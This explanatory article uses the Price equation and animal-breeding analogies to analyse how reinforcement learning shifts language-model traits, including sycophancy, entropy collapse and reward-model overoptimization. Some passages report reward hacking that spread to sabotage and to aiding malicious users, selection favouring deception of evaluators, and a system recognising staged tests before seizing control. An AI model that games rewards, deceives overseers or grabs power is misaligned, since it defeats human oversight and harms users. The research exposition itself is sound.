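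ω = P′ / P

Let E stand for an average under the old policy, and Δs for any change in a pair's own score during the step. Multiplying by ω converts an average under the old policy into one under the new policy. The new trait level is therefore E[ω(s + Δs)], and the change in T is

ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs]

Probabilities add up to 1 before and after the step, so E[ω] = 1. The first two terms then equal the covariance of ω and s, which gives the Price equation:

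ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive when the step favours outputs with high trait scores. In the earlier example, 10% of outputs mentioned goblins and one step made each of them 1.2 times as likely. The covariance is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, the rise from 10% to 12%.

The other part, E[ωΔs], is the transmission term. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, such as whether it contains a joke, because a given text stays the same when the model changes. It may be nonzero for a trait that researchers measure inside the model, such as how strongly part of the network responds to a text, because training alters the network.

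The transmission term is large in breeding. In the example flock, the chosen parents averaged 14 points above the flock (the selection term), but their offspring averaged only 5.6 points above it, so the transmission term is −8.4 points. Outputs have no such loss, so the counterpart of heritability is 1 for traits of the text.

### Reward in the place of fitness

The Price equation holds whatever determines ω. To bring in the reward r, suppose that training multiplies each output's starting probability by an exponential of its reward:

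new probability = starting probability × exp(βr) / Z

Here β is the strength of the optimization, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that this tilted policy is the ideal end point of a common kind of reinforcement learning, in which the developer penalizes the model for moving away from its starting policy. A weaker penalty means a larger β.

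If β rises by a small amount δ, each output's probability changes by a factor of about 1 + δ(r − r̄), where r̄ is the current average reward. With this factor as ω, the selection term becomes δ × Cov(r, s). The reward is also a trait of the output, and its covariance with itself is its variance. As β rises, therefore:

- the average reward rises at the rate Var(r)
- the average of any other trait changes at the rate Cov(r, s)

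The rule for the reward corresponds to the geneticist Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem that natural selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Karev's *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* notes that Fisher made exceptions for mutation, migration, a changing environment and random sampling. The rule for other traits corresponds to the correlated response in animals. For each unit of reward gained, the trait changes by Cov(r, s) / Var(r), the same ratio of covariance to variance that breeders use.

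Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Half of its correct answers contain a joke, but only 30% of its wrong ones do. The covariance of the reward with jokes is 0.042, one fifth of the reward's variance of 0.21, so every 10-point gain in accuracy raises the share of answers with jokes by 2 points. When all the answers are correct, that share has risen from 36% to 50%, although the reward never depended on jokes.

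The tilted policy also has a counterpart of selection intensity. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) approximates its KL divergence from the starting policy as ½β²Var(r) when β is small. If rewards are normally distributed, the formula is exact for any β, and the average reward rises by √(2 × KL) standard deviations. The parents in the example flock stood 1.40 standard deviations above average, and raising the average reward that far takes a KL divergence of 0.98 nats.

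Developers usually train by gradient ascent, which follows a different path. They calculate which direction of change in the weights would raise the average reward fastest, then move the weights slightly in that direction. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable number for each output. The tilt raises this number in proportion to the output's reward, but the gradient changes it in proportion to p(r − r̄), where p is the output's current probability, r is its reward, and r̄ is the average reward. If two outputs have the same reward and one is ten times as likely, the gradient changes the likelier one's number ten times as much.

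*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) therefore describes selection equations of this kind as an idealization of real training. According to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), both rules eventually concentrate probability on the options with the highest reward, but only the tilt preserves the proportions among options that tie for best. A variant called natural gradient ascent, which corrects for how likely each option already is, follows the tilt exactly.

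### Experiments on trait hitchhiking

The Price equation, written in terms of ω, holds under any of these rules. Soubki and colleagues used it to study untargeted changes in behaviour, which they call trait hitchhiking. This is closer to the correlated response in breeding than to the genetic hitchhiking of neighbouring alleles.

The researchers began with a table of 512 prompts, each with 16 possible outputs that were equally likely at the start. Every output had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward. Some outputs also had a trait that did not affect the reward but was either more common or less common among high-quality outputs. They trained this policy for 2,000 updates with GRPO, a method that draws several outputs for the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

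The trait spread when it was associated with high quality and became rarer when it was associated with low quality. The Price equation necessarily reproduced these changes exactly, because it is an identity and the researchers could list every output. When they estimated the covariance from samples instead, 64 samples per update were enough to keep the final error to about half a percentage point.

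The next test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each prompt included a hint from a user, such as a guess that the answer was B, but the model earned a reward only for the correct answer. The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control group had no hints in training.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave each model 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints. They compared how often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested another. A score of 0 means the hint had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model always copied it. After 100 updates, the models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. For the models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time,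 or with no hints, the score stayed near 0.

The covariance between copying and reward explains most of this pattern. The model could write at most 16 tokens, or pieces of words, so it had little room to work anything out. A model that could not do the arithmetic at all would have these chances of being right:

| Accuracy of training hints | If it copies the hint | If it guesses another answer |
|---|---|---|
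| 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 75% | 75% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 3% |

Copying the hinted answer has no covariance with reward when hints are right 25% of the time, and the covariance is positive when they are right more often. When hints are right only 10% of the time, the covariance is negative, so the model could have earned slightly more reward by avoiding the hinted answer, but it did not noticeably learn to do so in 100 updates.

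Unlike the trait in the table of outputs, copying hints helped to earn the reward. It is more like the large appetite of meat chickens, which is useful in one setting and harmful in another. Copying was useful when hints were often right and harmful when the researchers made all of them wrong. The Price equation's estimate was within 0.033 of the measured change in sycophancy in every condition.

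For the last test, Soubki and colleagues looked inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, as it trained on school mathematics problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Before training, they chose 15 features: the five most associated with correct answers, the five most associated with wrong ones, and five with almost no association with either. They then trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, so a given text always produced the same feature scores, which made the transmission term zero.

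Over 20 updates, the features associated with correct answers generally became more active and those associated with wrong answers less active, while the neutral ones changed little. The estimated and observed changes had a correlation of 0.98. But each estimate used the policy after the update as well as the one before, so the two would have matched exactly without sampling error, and the correlation measures how accurately the researchers sampled. The direction of the changes is a better guide to what a developer could have foreseen, because the researchers measured each feature's association with reward before training began.

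### Cheating that led to wider misbehaviour

Anthropic's researchers have seen a much more serious unintended change. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks that Anthropic used for its own models. The model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage, though the programming reward targeted none of these behaviors.

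Soubki and colleagues propose trait hitchhiking as one way such wider misbehaviour can arise, but they did not measure it in Anthropic's experiment. A successful Price estimate would not by itself confirm this, because the equation holds for any trait of the text, whatever the cause. Researchers would also need to know whether the outputs that earned high rewards in training already showed more of the other misbehaviour. If so, selection among those outputs could explain the change; otherwise, the model must have extended what it learned from cheating to situations outside its training.

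A result from MacDiarmid and colleagues suggests that the second process matters. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The change in prompts may also have altered which traits accompanied cheating, so the result does not rule out hitchhiking.

### Why the equation cannot forecast on its own

The Price equation gives the change over one step from the covariance at that step. Calculating the next step requires the new covariance, which depends on further details of the distribution, and those change too. According to Karev, the biologist Richard Lewontin was apparently the first to notice this limitation. Breeders deal with it by assuming that heritability changes slowly. It often does, so they can use the breeder's equation for several generations, but their forecasts fail when it doesn't.

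Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer. Poor answers earn a reward of 0, flattering ones earn 1, and excellent ones, which contain no flattery, earn 2. The tilted policy then changes as follows:

| Strength of optimization, β | Poor | Flattering | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 2 | 13% | 62% | 24% |
| 4 | 1% | 26% | 74% |

Flattery has a positive covariance with reward at the start, so it spreads until the average reward reaches 1. It then declines, because flattering answers now earn less reward than average. The Price equation is correct at every point, but a developer who projected the starting covariance forward would wrongly expect flattery to keep spreading.

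Karev shows that forecasts are possible when both the selection rule and the whole starting distribution are known. The later rows of the table, for instance, follow from the first row and the three rewards. A developer would rarely know that much about a language model. If excellent answers made up one in a billion at the start instead of 2%, no ordinary sample would reveal them. Real training also does not follow the tilt exactly. In the experiment on internal features, most of the change happened within three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving, so a projection from the first few updates would have failed.

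Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that their method accounts for changes only after they have happened. They write that forecasting changes would require a rule for how the policy and the trait measurements evolve, which researchers might derive from extra assumptions or fit to experiments.

### What training has instead of parents and genes

In the table of 512 prompts, every output had its own adjustable number, so an update on one prompt left all the others unchanged. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, which may be why mentions of goblins also became more common in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. The nearest equivalent in animals is pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. A developer who measures covariances only on the prompts used in training can miss such changes on other prompts.

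Outputs also have no pairs of alleles. A policy therefore cannot carry harmful recessive alleles that stay hidden until relatives mate, and it lacks the random draw of parental alleles that renews half of a breeding population's variance in each generation.

Without recombination, a tilted policy only changes how likely each existing output is, so it can do no better than the best of them. This limit is not severe, because a language model gives some probability to every possible text, including the best that anyone could write. The practical limit is whether training can make such a text likely enough to appear.

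Because a model uses the same weights for every problem, it can combine skills that it learned on separate problems, much as recombination combines alleles from separate parents. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will write the full solution about once in a million attempts, so a developer who draws a few thousand outputs will probably never see it. If practice on easier problems raises the model's success at each step to 90%, the full solution appears about once in eight attempts. The Price equation still holds across such a change, but nobody could estimate the change from a few thousand outputs of the old policy, because those outputs would probably not include the solution.

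Breeders also wait for chance to produce better animals, whereas gradient training calculates a useful direction in which to change each weight. In reinforcement learning, the developer samples several outputs, scores them and makes the better ones more common, which is selection among outputs. There is no selection among models, because training adjusts a single model, and some writers conclude from this that gradient training is not selection at all.

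*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) extends that equation to updates of a single set of parameters. In Frank's scheme, each update is a force towards better performance multiplied by a metric, which rescales the movement in different directions. For natural selection, the metric is the covariance matrix of the population's traits, so a population cannot move in a direction in which it doesn't vary. Plain gradient descent has a constant metric and no such restriction on its weights. Frank obtains natural selection, Newton's method and most common training algorithms as special cases. Because the scheme covers so many processes, the fact that two of them fit it is poor evidence that they will have the same side effects.

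Training would resemble breeding even less if AI systems designed their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case, with humans deciding how much computing power each design receives. A successor may have little in common with its parent, so the transmission term can outweigh selection, and the designs' average success can fall from one generation to the next. Harris proves that success converges on the highest reachable level if success has an upper limit and every design has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants like itself. In this model, if deceiving human evaluators adds to a design's success, selection favours deception along with capability.

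### Natural selection or selective breeding?

The choice of analogy matters to writers on AI risk because natural selection is more alarming than selective breeding. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on what natural selection can explain about advanced AI, describes natural selection as ruthlessly competitive, with altruism and cooperation evolving only under specific conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI could end up with aims its developers never intended, just as humans invented contraception even though natural selection favoured those who reproduced.

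Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, had already rejected this comparison in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He considered animal breeding a better analogy because developers can shape training deliberately, and he thought it supported "a much more tentative conclusion". If people bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, he thought they would quite likely succeed across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thought it might not break down until far beyond present human abilities.

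The LessWrong post *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes the case at greater length. Breeders choose the selection criterion and the conditions in which animals live, as developers choose rewards and training tasks. The post offers dogs as a reassuring example, since people bred them to live alongside humans and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. It argues that developers are better placed than breeders because gradient training adjusts every weight and language models can represent ideas such as human welfare, which dogs' genes do not encode. The post concedes that a model can understand such an idea without acting on it, and that rewarding a model for being pleasant to use can make it endorse users' delusions.

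Defenders of the older analogy reply that breeding leaves out the most dangerous part, a large change in circumstances. Humans evolved as hunter-gatherers with few options, then built a technological world in which they could satisfy their desires without having children. An AI system might similarly go from answering questions under supervision to having the means to take control. Developers could not test its behaviour in that position beforehand, because a capable system would probably recognize a staged opportunity. Another objection is that selection shapes only what the selector can detect. Tigers are bright orange because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green, and an AI could likewise have a conspicuous flaw that its developers' tests cannot detect.

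Supporters of the breeding analogy answer that developers can train a model on billions of examples, and that neural networks tend to learn simple rules rather than arbitrary ones that happen to pass the tests. This makes a very strange result less likely, but the simplest rule that fits the training data may still be one the developers did not want.

The breeding record includes changes of environment, and it is less reassuring than the example of dogs suggests. Meat chickens do well until slaughter, but farmers have to ration feed for the hens they keep for breeding. Christiano's argument similarly relies on people who watch the results and correct them, so it is less reassuring where mistakes are hard to see or impossible to reverse. Neither analogy provides direct evidence about how an AI system would generalize to having far more power than it had in training.

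John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that a single mechanism links failures in education, economics, ecology, neuroscience and machine learning. Selecting on an imperfect proxy for a goal, or rewarding it, creates pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal. On this account, breeding and reward training share the problem even though they produce variation differently. John and colleagues add that the failure is often only partial, and that its extent depends on what limits the pressure and how easily the optimizer can find cases where the proxy is wrong.

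## Does training on a reward use up the variety of a model's outputs?

When training follows the tilted policy, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, so progress stops once every output earns the same reward. This is easiest to see in a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds solutions to a problem. It scores a population of candidate solutions, keeps the best as parents, and builds the next generation by mixing the parents' parts and occasionally changing a part at random.

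Suppose each candidate is a row of 100 switches and scores one point for each switch that is on. The program sets the first candidates' switches at random, so their scores average 50 points with a standard deviation of 5. Each child copies every switch from one of its two parents, chosen at random, so heritability is 1, and keeping the best fifth raises the average by 1.40 × 5, or 7 points. Once 90% of the switches are on, the standard deviation is 3 and the gain is 4.2 points. A very large population would have all 100 switches on after about a dozen generations.

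A small population usually gets stuck before every switch is on. If only ten candidates become parents in each generation, chance removes the "on" setting from some positions before selection can spread it. Robertson's fixation formula, adapted to candidates that carry one copy of each switch instead of two, gives each switch roughly a 94% chance of ending up on. The population would then settle at about 94 points, with the same six switches off in every candidate. Programmers call this premature convergence, and only mutation can restore the lost settings.

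A population with every switch on and a population stuck at 94 points are equally uniform, but only the second has lost variation it needed to improve. Similarly, a language model whose answers are all alike may have learned to answer correctly, or it may have lost answers it still needs.

### When every answer gets the same reward

Developers often train models on mathematics and programming with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the formula for an answer's advantage, A, which determines how much more or less likely training makes it:

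A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. If one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every answer has the same reward, so the group provides no training signal.

A model that gets a problem right with probability s produces such a group with probability s⁸ + (1 − s)⁸:

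| Success rate | Groups of eight with equal rewards | Variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 17% | 0.16 |
| 95% | 66% | 0.05 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.01 |

Very hard problems therefore waste as many samples as very easy ones. The waste matters more on the hard problems, because the model has yet to learn them. Cui and colleagues discarded both kinds of group in their experiments.

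Dividing by the standard deviation of the reward partly makes up for shrinking variance. Suppose one training step multiplies each answer's probability by 1 + δA, where δ is a small number and A is the answer's reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. The average reward then rises by δ times the standard deviation. Without the division, it would rise by δ times the variance. This is the breeder's equation with δ as the selection intensity and a heritability of 1. As a model's success rate goes from 50% to 95%, the variance falls by 81% but the standard deviation falls by only 56%.

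The division has a drawback when the reward comes from a reward model. Such scores vary continuously, so the answers in a group rarely all get the same score. If eight answers score between 0.90 and 0.91, GRPO makes their differences as large as if the scores had run from 0 to 1, and some of those differences will be the reward model's errors.

Easy problems quickly come to dominate training, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialized in mathematics, on about 7,500 competition problems, drawing a group of eight answers to each. Over 20 passes through the problems, the share of groups with seven or eight right answers rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

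### A law relating entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues tracked the variety of outputs, measured as entropy, while training 11 open models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. The models came from four families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Both figures were above 90% by update 800, a third of the way through training.

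One curve described all of these runs:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

R is the model's accuracy on test problems, and H is its average entropy per token. The researchers fitted a and b separately for each model and type of problem, and these two numbers were enough to fit more than 200 measurements. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, accuracy is 26% at an entropy of 1, 47% at 0.5 and 60% at zero. Entropy cannot go below zero, so accuracy cannot exceed b − a, which is 60% in this example. Like Robertson's limit, this ceiling can be calculated from quantities that researchers can estimate early on.

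The reason entropy falls is another case of the correlated response. A policy's entropy is the average of −log p over its outputs, where p is an output's probability. If −log p is the unselected trait, then as the strength of optimization β rises, entropy changes at the rate

−Cov(r, log p)

Entropy therefore falls when likely outputs get more reward than unlikely ones, and rises when a rare output gets more reward than common ones. In the earlier example with poor, flattering and excellent answers, entropy rises from 0.75 to 0.91 nats as the better answers become more common, then falls to 0.61 as excellent answers take over. Cui and colleagues derived the corresponding rule for single tokens and found that it matched the changes they measured. In their runs the covariance was positive for most of training because the models were already fairly confident in their right answers.

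The close fit does not prove that accuracy stopped rising because entropy ran out. Both quantities change fast at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could relate them even if neither limited the other. Cui and colleagues fitted the law only to runs in which nothing kept entropy from falling, and they found that models did better when training limited the updates that reduced entropy most.

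Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether accuracy can rise without a loss of entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an extra reward for entropy that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting value. Entropy fell sharply, recovered, and then fluctuated around that value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for school students, kept rising and passed that of an ordinary run, in which entropy collapsed and accuracy levelled off early. The ceiling in the entropy law therefore applies to one way of training, and a model trained another way can exceed it.

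Jin and colleagues also correlated entropy with average accuracy during training. If the entropy law held on every test, the rank correlation would always be −1. It was −0.89 on programming problems, but between −0.15 and 0.42 on five sets of mathematics problems and 0.63 on a test of following instructions. The law therefore failed on mathematics, the only subject they had trained the model on.

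### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones?

Some of the lost entropy comes simply from getting more answers right. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the entropy of a model's answers to a prompt into three parts:

H = h(ρ) + ρ × H⁺ + (1 − ρ) × H⁻

Here ρ is the share of answers that are right, H⁺ is the entropy among the right answers, and H⁻ is the entropy among the wrong ones. h(ρ) measures the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and is at most 0.69 nats. In their measurements, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of right ones.

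Suppose the entropy of the model's right answers, H⁺, is 20 nats and the entropy of its wrong answers, H⁻, is 80. If accuracy rises from 30% to 90% while H⁺ and H⁻ stay the same, total entropy falls from 62.6 nats to 26.3. The model has lost more than half of its entropy, but its right answers are as varied as before. A harmful loss of variety would lower H⁺, and the total alone doesn't show whether that has happened.

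Entropy has a second weakness as a measure of useful variety. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that entropy counts two wordings of the same solution as different outputs. A model that settles on one way of phrasing its algebra loses entropy without losing any method of solving problems.

Jin and colleagues found a sign that learning does not account for all of the fall in entropy. Before training, their model generally gave right answers a higher probability than wrong ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. The probability of wrong answers rose especially in runs where entropy fell furthest.

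### What happens when models get many tries

Giving a model many attempts at each problem tests more directly whether it has lost right answers. The measure, called pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers usually draw more than k answers and average over all possible sets of k, which makes the estimate less noisy.

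Suppose a model solves each of ten problems on 10% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@100 is almost 100%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on six problems and reduces it to zero on the other four, pass@1 rises to 54% while pass@100 falls to 60%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve four of the problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern by comparing trained models with their base models. The trained models solved more problems when each model got one try per problem. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems that included images. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about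 nine percentage points at 128 tries. In one of the researchers' own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries steadily fell.

With so many tries, a model may reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest problems in one set. The base model and the trained model each solved 25 of these problems. The base model solved 24 of its 25 with at least one sound line of reasoning, and the trained model 23. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a wrong program seldom passes every test.

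Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are, until its entropy matched the base model's. With many tries, the trained model then did slightly better than before, but still worse than the base model. Low entropy therefore explains only part of the loss. Training had changed which answers the model was likely to give, and adding randomness did not restore the missing ones.

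The results from Jin and colleagues also look different by this measure. Higher entropy went with a higher pass@64 on all five sets of mathematics problems, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.59, but the correlations were slightly negative on the programming and instruction tests.

### How training loses right answers

A reward for correctness scores two right answers equally, but training on it can still eliminate one of them. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar show that the effect depends on the training method. In their analysis of STaR, which trains a model on its own correct solutions, the most common right answer gains on the others until it is the only one left. Under GRPO, two right answers to the same problem have the same advantage, so selection leaves the ratio between them unchanged, but the ratio still drifts because each update uses a small random sample.

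This is the same process as drift in a flock, and their equation for it has the form that geneticists use. Suppose each update moves the policy a fraction η of the way towards the mix in a sample of B answers. On average, the chance that two random answers differ then shrinks by a factor of 1 − η²/B. If η is 1, the sample replaces the old policy entirely, as offspring replace their parents. A sample of eight would then remove half the variety in about five updates, compared with about 550 if η is 0.1. The size of the steps therefore matters far more than in breeding, where each generation fully replaces the last.

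Huang and colleagues isolated this effect by giving every answer the same reward of 1, without subtracting the group's average. The reward favoured no answer over another, so the model was simply trained on its own outputs. They proved that expected entropy still falls under certain conditions, and it fell in their experiment. It also fell when they gave every answer a reward of −1, even though penalizing common answers might be expected to spread the policy out. In ordinary reward training, making the updates less noisy reduced the loss of entropy, which suggests that drift contributes there too.

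Rare answers are also less likely to be sampled. An answer with a probability of 20% has an 83% chance of appearing at least once in eight samples, compared with 8% for an answer with a probability of 1%. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove that right answers that were already likely are therefore more likely to be reinforced. They call this selection bias and describe a second bias, in which each right answer gains in proportion to its starting probability. On its own, a proportional gain would leave the mix of right answers unchanged, so most of the loss of variety must come from right answers that were not sampled.

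Models lose more variety when they are trained on few problems or similar ones. Jin and colleagues trained models on subsets drawn from about 17,000 mathematics problems, and entropy ended lower when the subset was smaller. Among subsets of the same size, it was nearly always lower when the problems resembled each other. Yet a model trained on about 600 problems was roughly as accurate as one trained on all of them, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could miss the greater loss of variety.

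Unlike genetic drift, which can eliminate an allele, training never removes an answer completely. In practice the difference is often small, because the reward can't bring back an answer that almost never appears in a group of eight samples.

### Gains that the losses hide

Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ones. On the AIME 2024 problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. However, they tested models of at most 32 billion parameters, trained with the methods of early 2025. Later studies found gains as well as losses.

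Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, gave three related models 640 tries at each of 60 AIME problems. The first was a base model, the second was trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, and the third was the second after further training on a reward. In any pair of these models, each solved some problems that the other failed, so each stage of training gained some problems and lost others. Both kinds of training reduced the variety of final answers, but reward training reduced it much more. The reward-trained model also failed more problems than the model it started from.

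Chen and colleagues followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable, mostly early on, but a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable as training continued. Chance accounts for some of the changes in both directions. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail it 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

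Their other experiment is less open to that objection. They sorted problems by how many of the model's eight answers were right, then trained a separate copy of the model on each group. Training only on problems where all eight answers were wrong raised pass@256 above the base model's on the two harder test sets, while training on problems the model already solved tended to lower it. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a problem's answers, so it provides no training signal when every answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the average, which pushed the model away from its usual mistakes.

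They explain the pattern by how quickly pass@256 reaches its maximum. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in eight is almost certain to solve it within 256. Further training on that problem cannot improve its pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the policy on the answers the model already prefers. A falling pass@256 can therefore hide learning on other problems.

### Which kind of exhaustion the data show

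Both kinds appear in the main run by Chen and colleagues. On the training problems, the variance in reward shrank mostly because the model had learned to solve them, which is equivalent to every switch being on. Only harder problems could have supplied new variance.

On two harder sets of test problems, the model stopped solving some problems that it could previously solve within 256 tries. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Rising accuracy cannot explain that fall, because average pass@1 barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%. In this run, every right answer earned a reward of 1 even when the whole group was right, so solved problems kept narrowing the policy. GRPO ignores such groups, but pass@256 still fell after GRPO on an easier test set, from 96.2% in the base model to 93.0%.

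The losses are real but smaller than the overall drop in variety suggests, as in the simulated livestock of Pook and colleagues, where nearly a quarter of the fixed loci had kept the worse allele. The evidence from language models comes mainly from mathematics and from models much smaller than the leading ones, and some of the differences come from very few problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, for instance, GRPO lowered pass@256 from 53.3% to 46.7%, a difference of two problems.

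How much the lost variety matters depends on the task. Gai and colleagues rewarded one group of models for higher entropy and another for lower entropy. Higher entropy improved results on Countdown, a number puzzle with many valid solutions, and worsened them on a set of mathematics problems with few. Lower entropy had the opposite effects.

All of these experiments used rewards that a program could check. With a learned reward for helpfulness or style, many different answers can be good, and the task may never be fully solved. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar cite comparisons in which variety held up while models learned from example answers, then dropped when training on human preferences began. In another study they cite, versions of Meta's Llama 2 trained on human preferences had a third to a sixth as much entropy per token as versions without this training when they wrote stories and suggested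 ideas, and their outputs clustered around a few themes.

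## Does harder optimization break the link between reward and what was wanted?

A program that checks answers to mathematics problems is rarely wrong, so the models in those experiments could lose variety without getting worse on average. A reward model only estimates what people would prefer, so training a policy to score well on it favours outputs that the reward model overrates as well as good ones.

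Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, is the simplest case to analyse because it amounts to one generation of breeding. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. This distance is the selection intensity, i. If the proxy's correlation with the target, r, is 0.6, the breeder's equation, R = i × r × σ_A, gives an expected gain of 3.24 × 0.6 = 1.94 standard deviations of the target.

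The target rises less than the proxy, but the outputs are still much better than before. Drawing 10,000 outputs instead of 1,000 raises the proxy gain to 3.85 and the target gain to 2.31, so the target keeps improving even as the gap between them grows.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If the proxy is the target plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, each extra point on the proxy brings on average this many points on the target:

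Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(noise))

This is the formula for heritability, with noise in place of everything that parents do not pass on predictably. More noise makes the fraction smaller but never negative. One generation of the breeder's equation therefore predicts a smaller gain in the target than the reward suggests, and a fall in the target needs some further cause.

### A relation that bends

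Economists and AI researchers call the general problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The law is often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The shortfall caused by noise is called regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, and calls this the easiest type to beat because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Breeders make a similar correction when they shrink estimated marker effects towards zero. The correction makes forecasts more accurate, but it does not change which candidate ranks first if every candidate's score is equally noisy.

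Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leads to cases where the proxy and the target are no longer related as they were in ordinary ones, and further optimization can then lower the target. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model will score still longer ones higher, even past the length at which they stop improving. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that strong optimization moves a policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

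Ordinary testing can miss such a bend. Suppose x is the proxy score in standard deviations from the mean, and the average target value at each score is 0.6x − 0.15x². The target then rises with the proxy up to x = 2 and falls beyond it. About 98% of outputs score below 2, so a test on typical outputs would show a clear positive correlation. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs usually scores well above 2, where the target falls as the proxy rises.

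Breeders have run into the same problem. Thinness in dairy cows went from an advantage to a disadvantage as milk yields rose, and genomic predictions become less accurate as selection changes the population.

### Rare, large errors

The target can also fall without any bend in its relationship to the proxy if the proxy's errors are occasionally enormous. Under a normal distribution, errors of five standard deviations are so rare that they hardly matter. Under a heavy-tailed distribution such as a power law, the chance of an error falls much more slowly with its size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) compares the two in a model where the proxy is the target plus an error. Normal errors produce only a weak form of Goodhart's law. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, the proxy and the target become negatively correlated among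 the top-scoring options.

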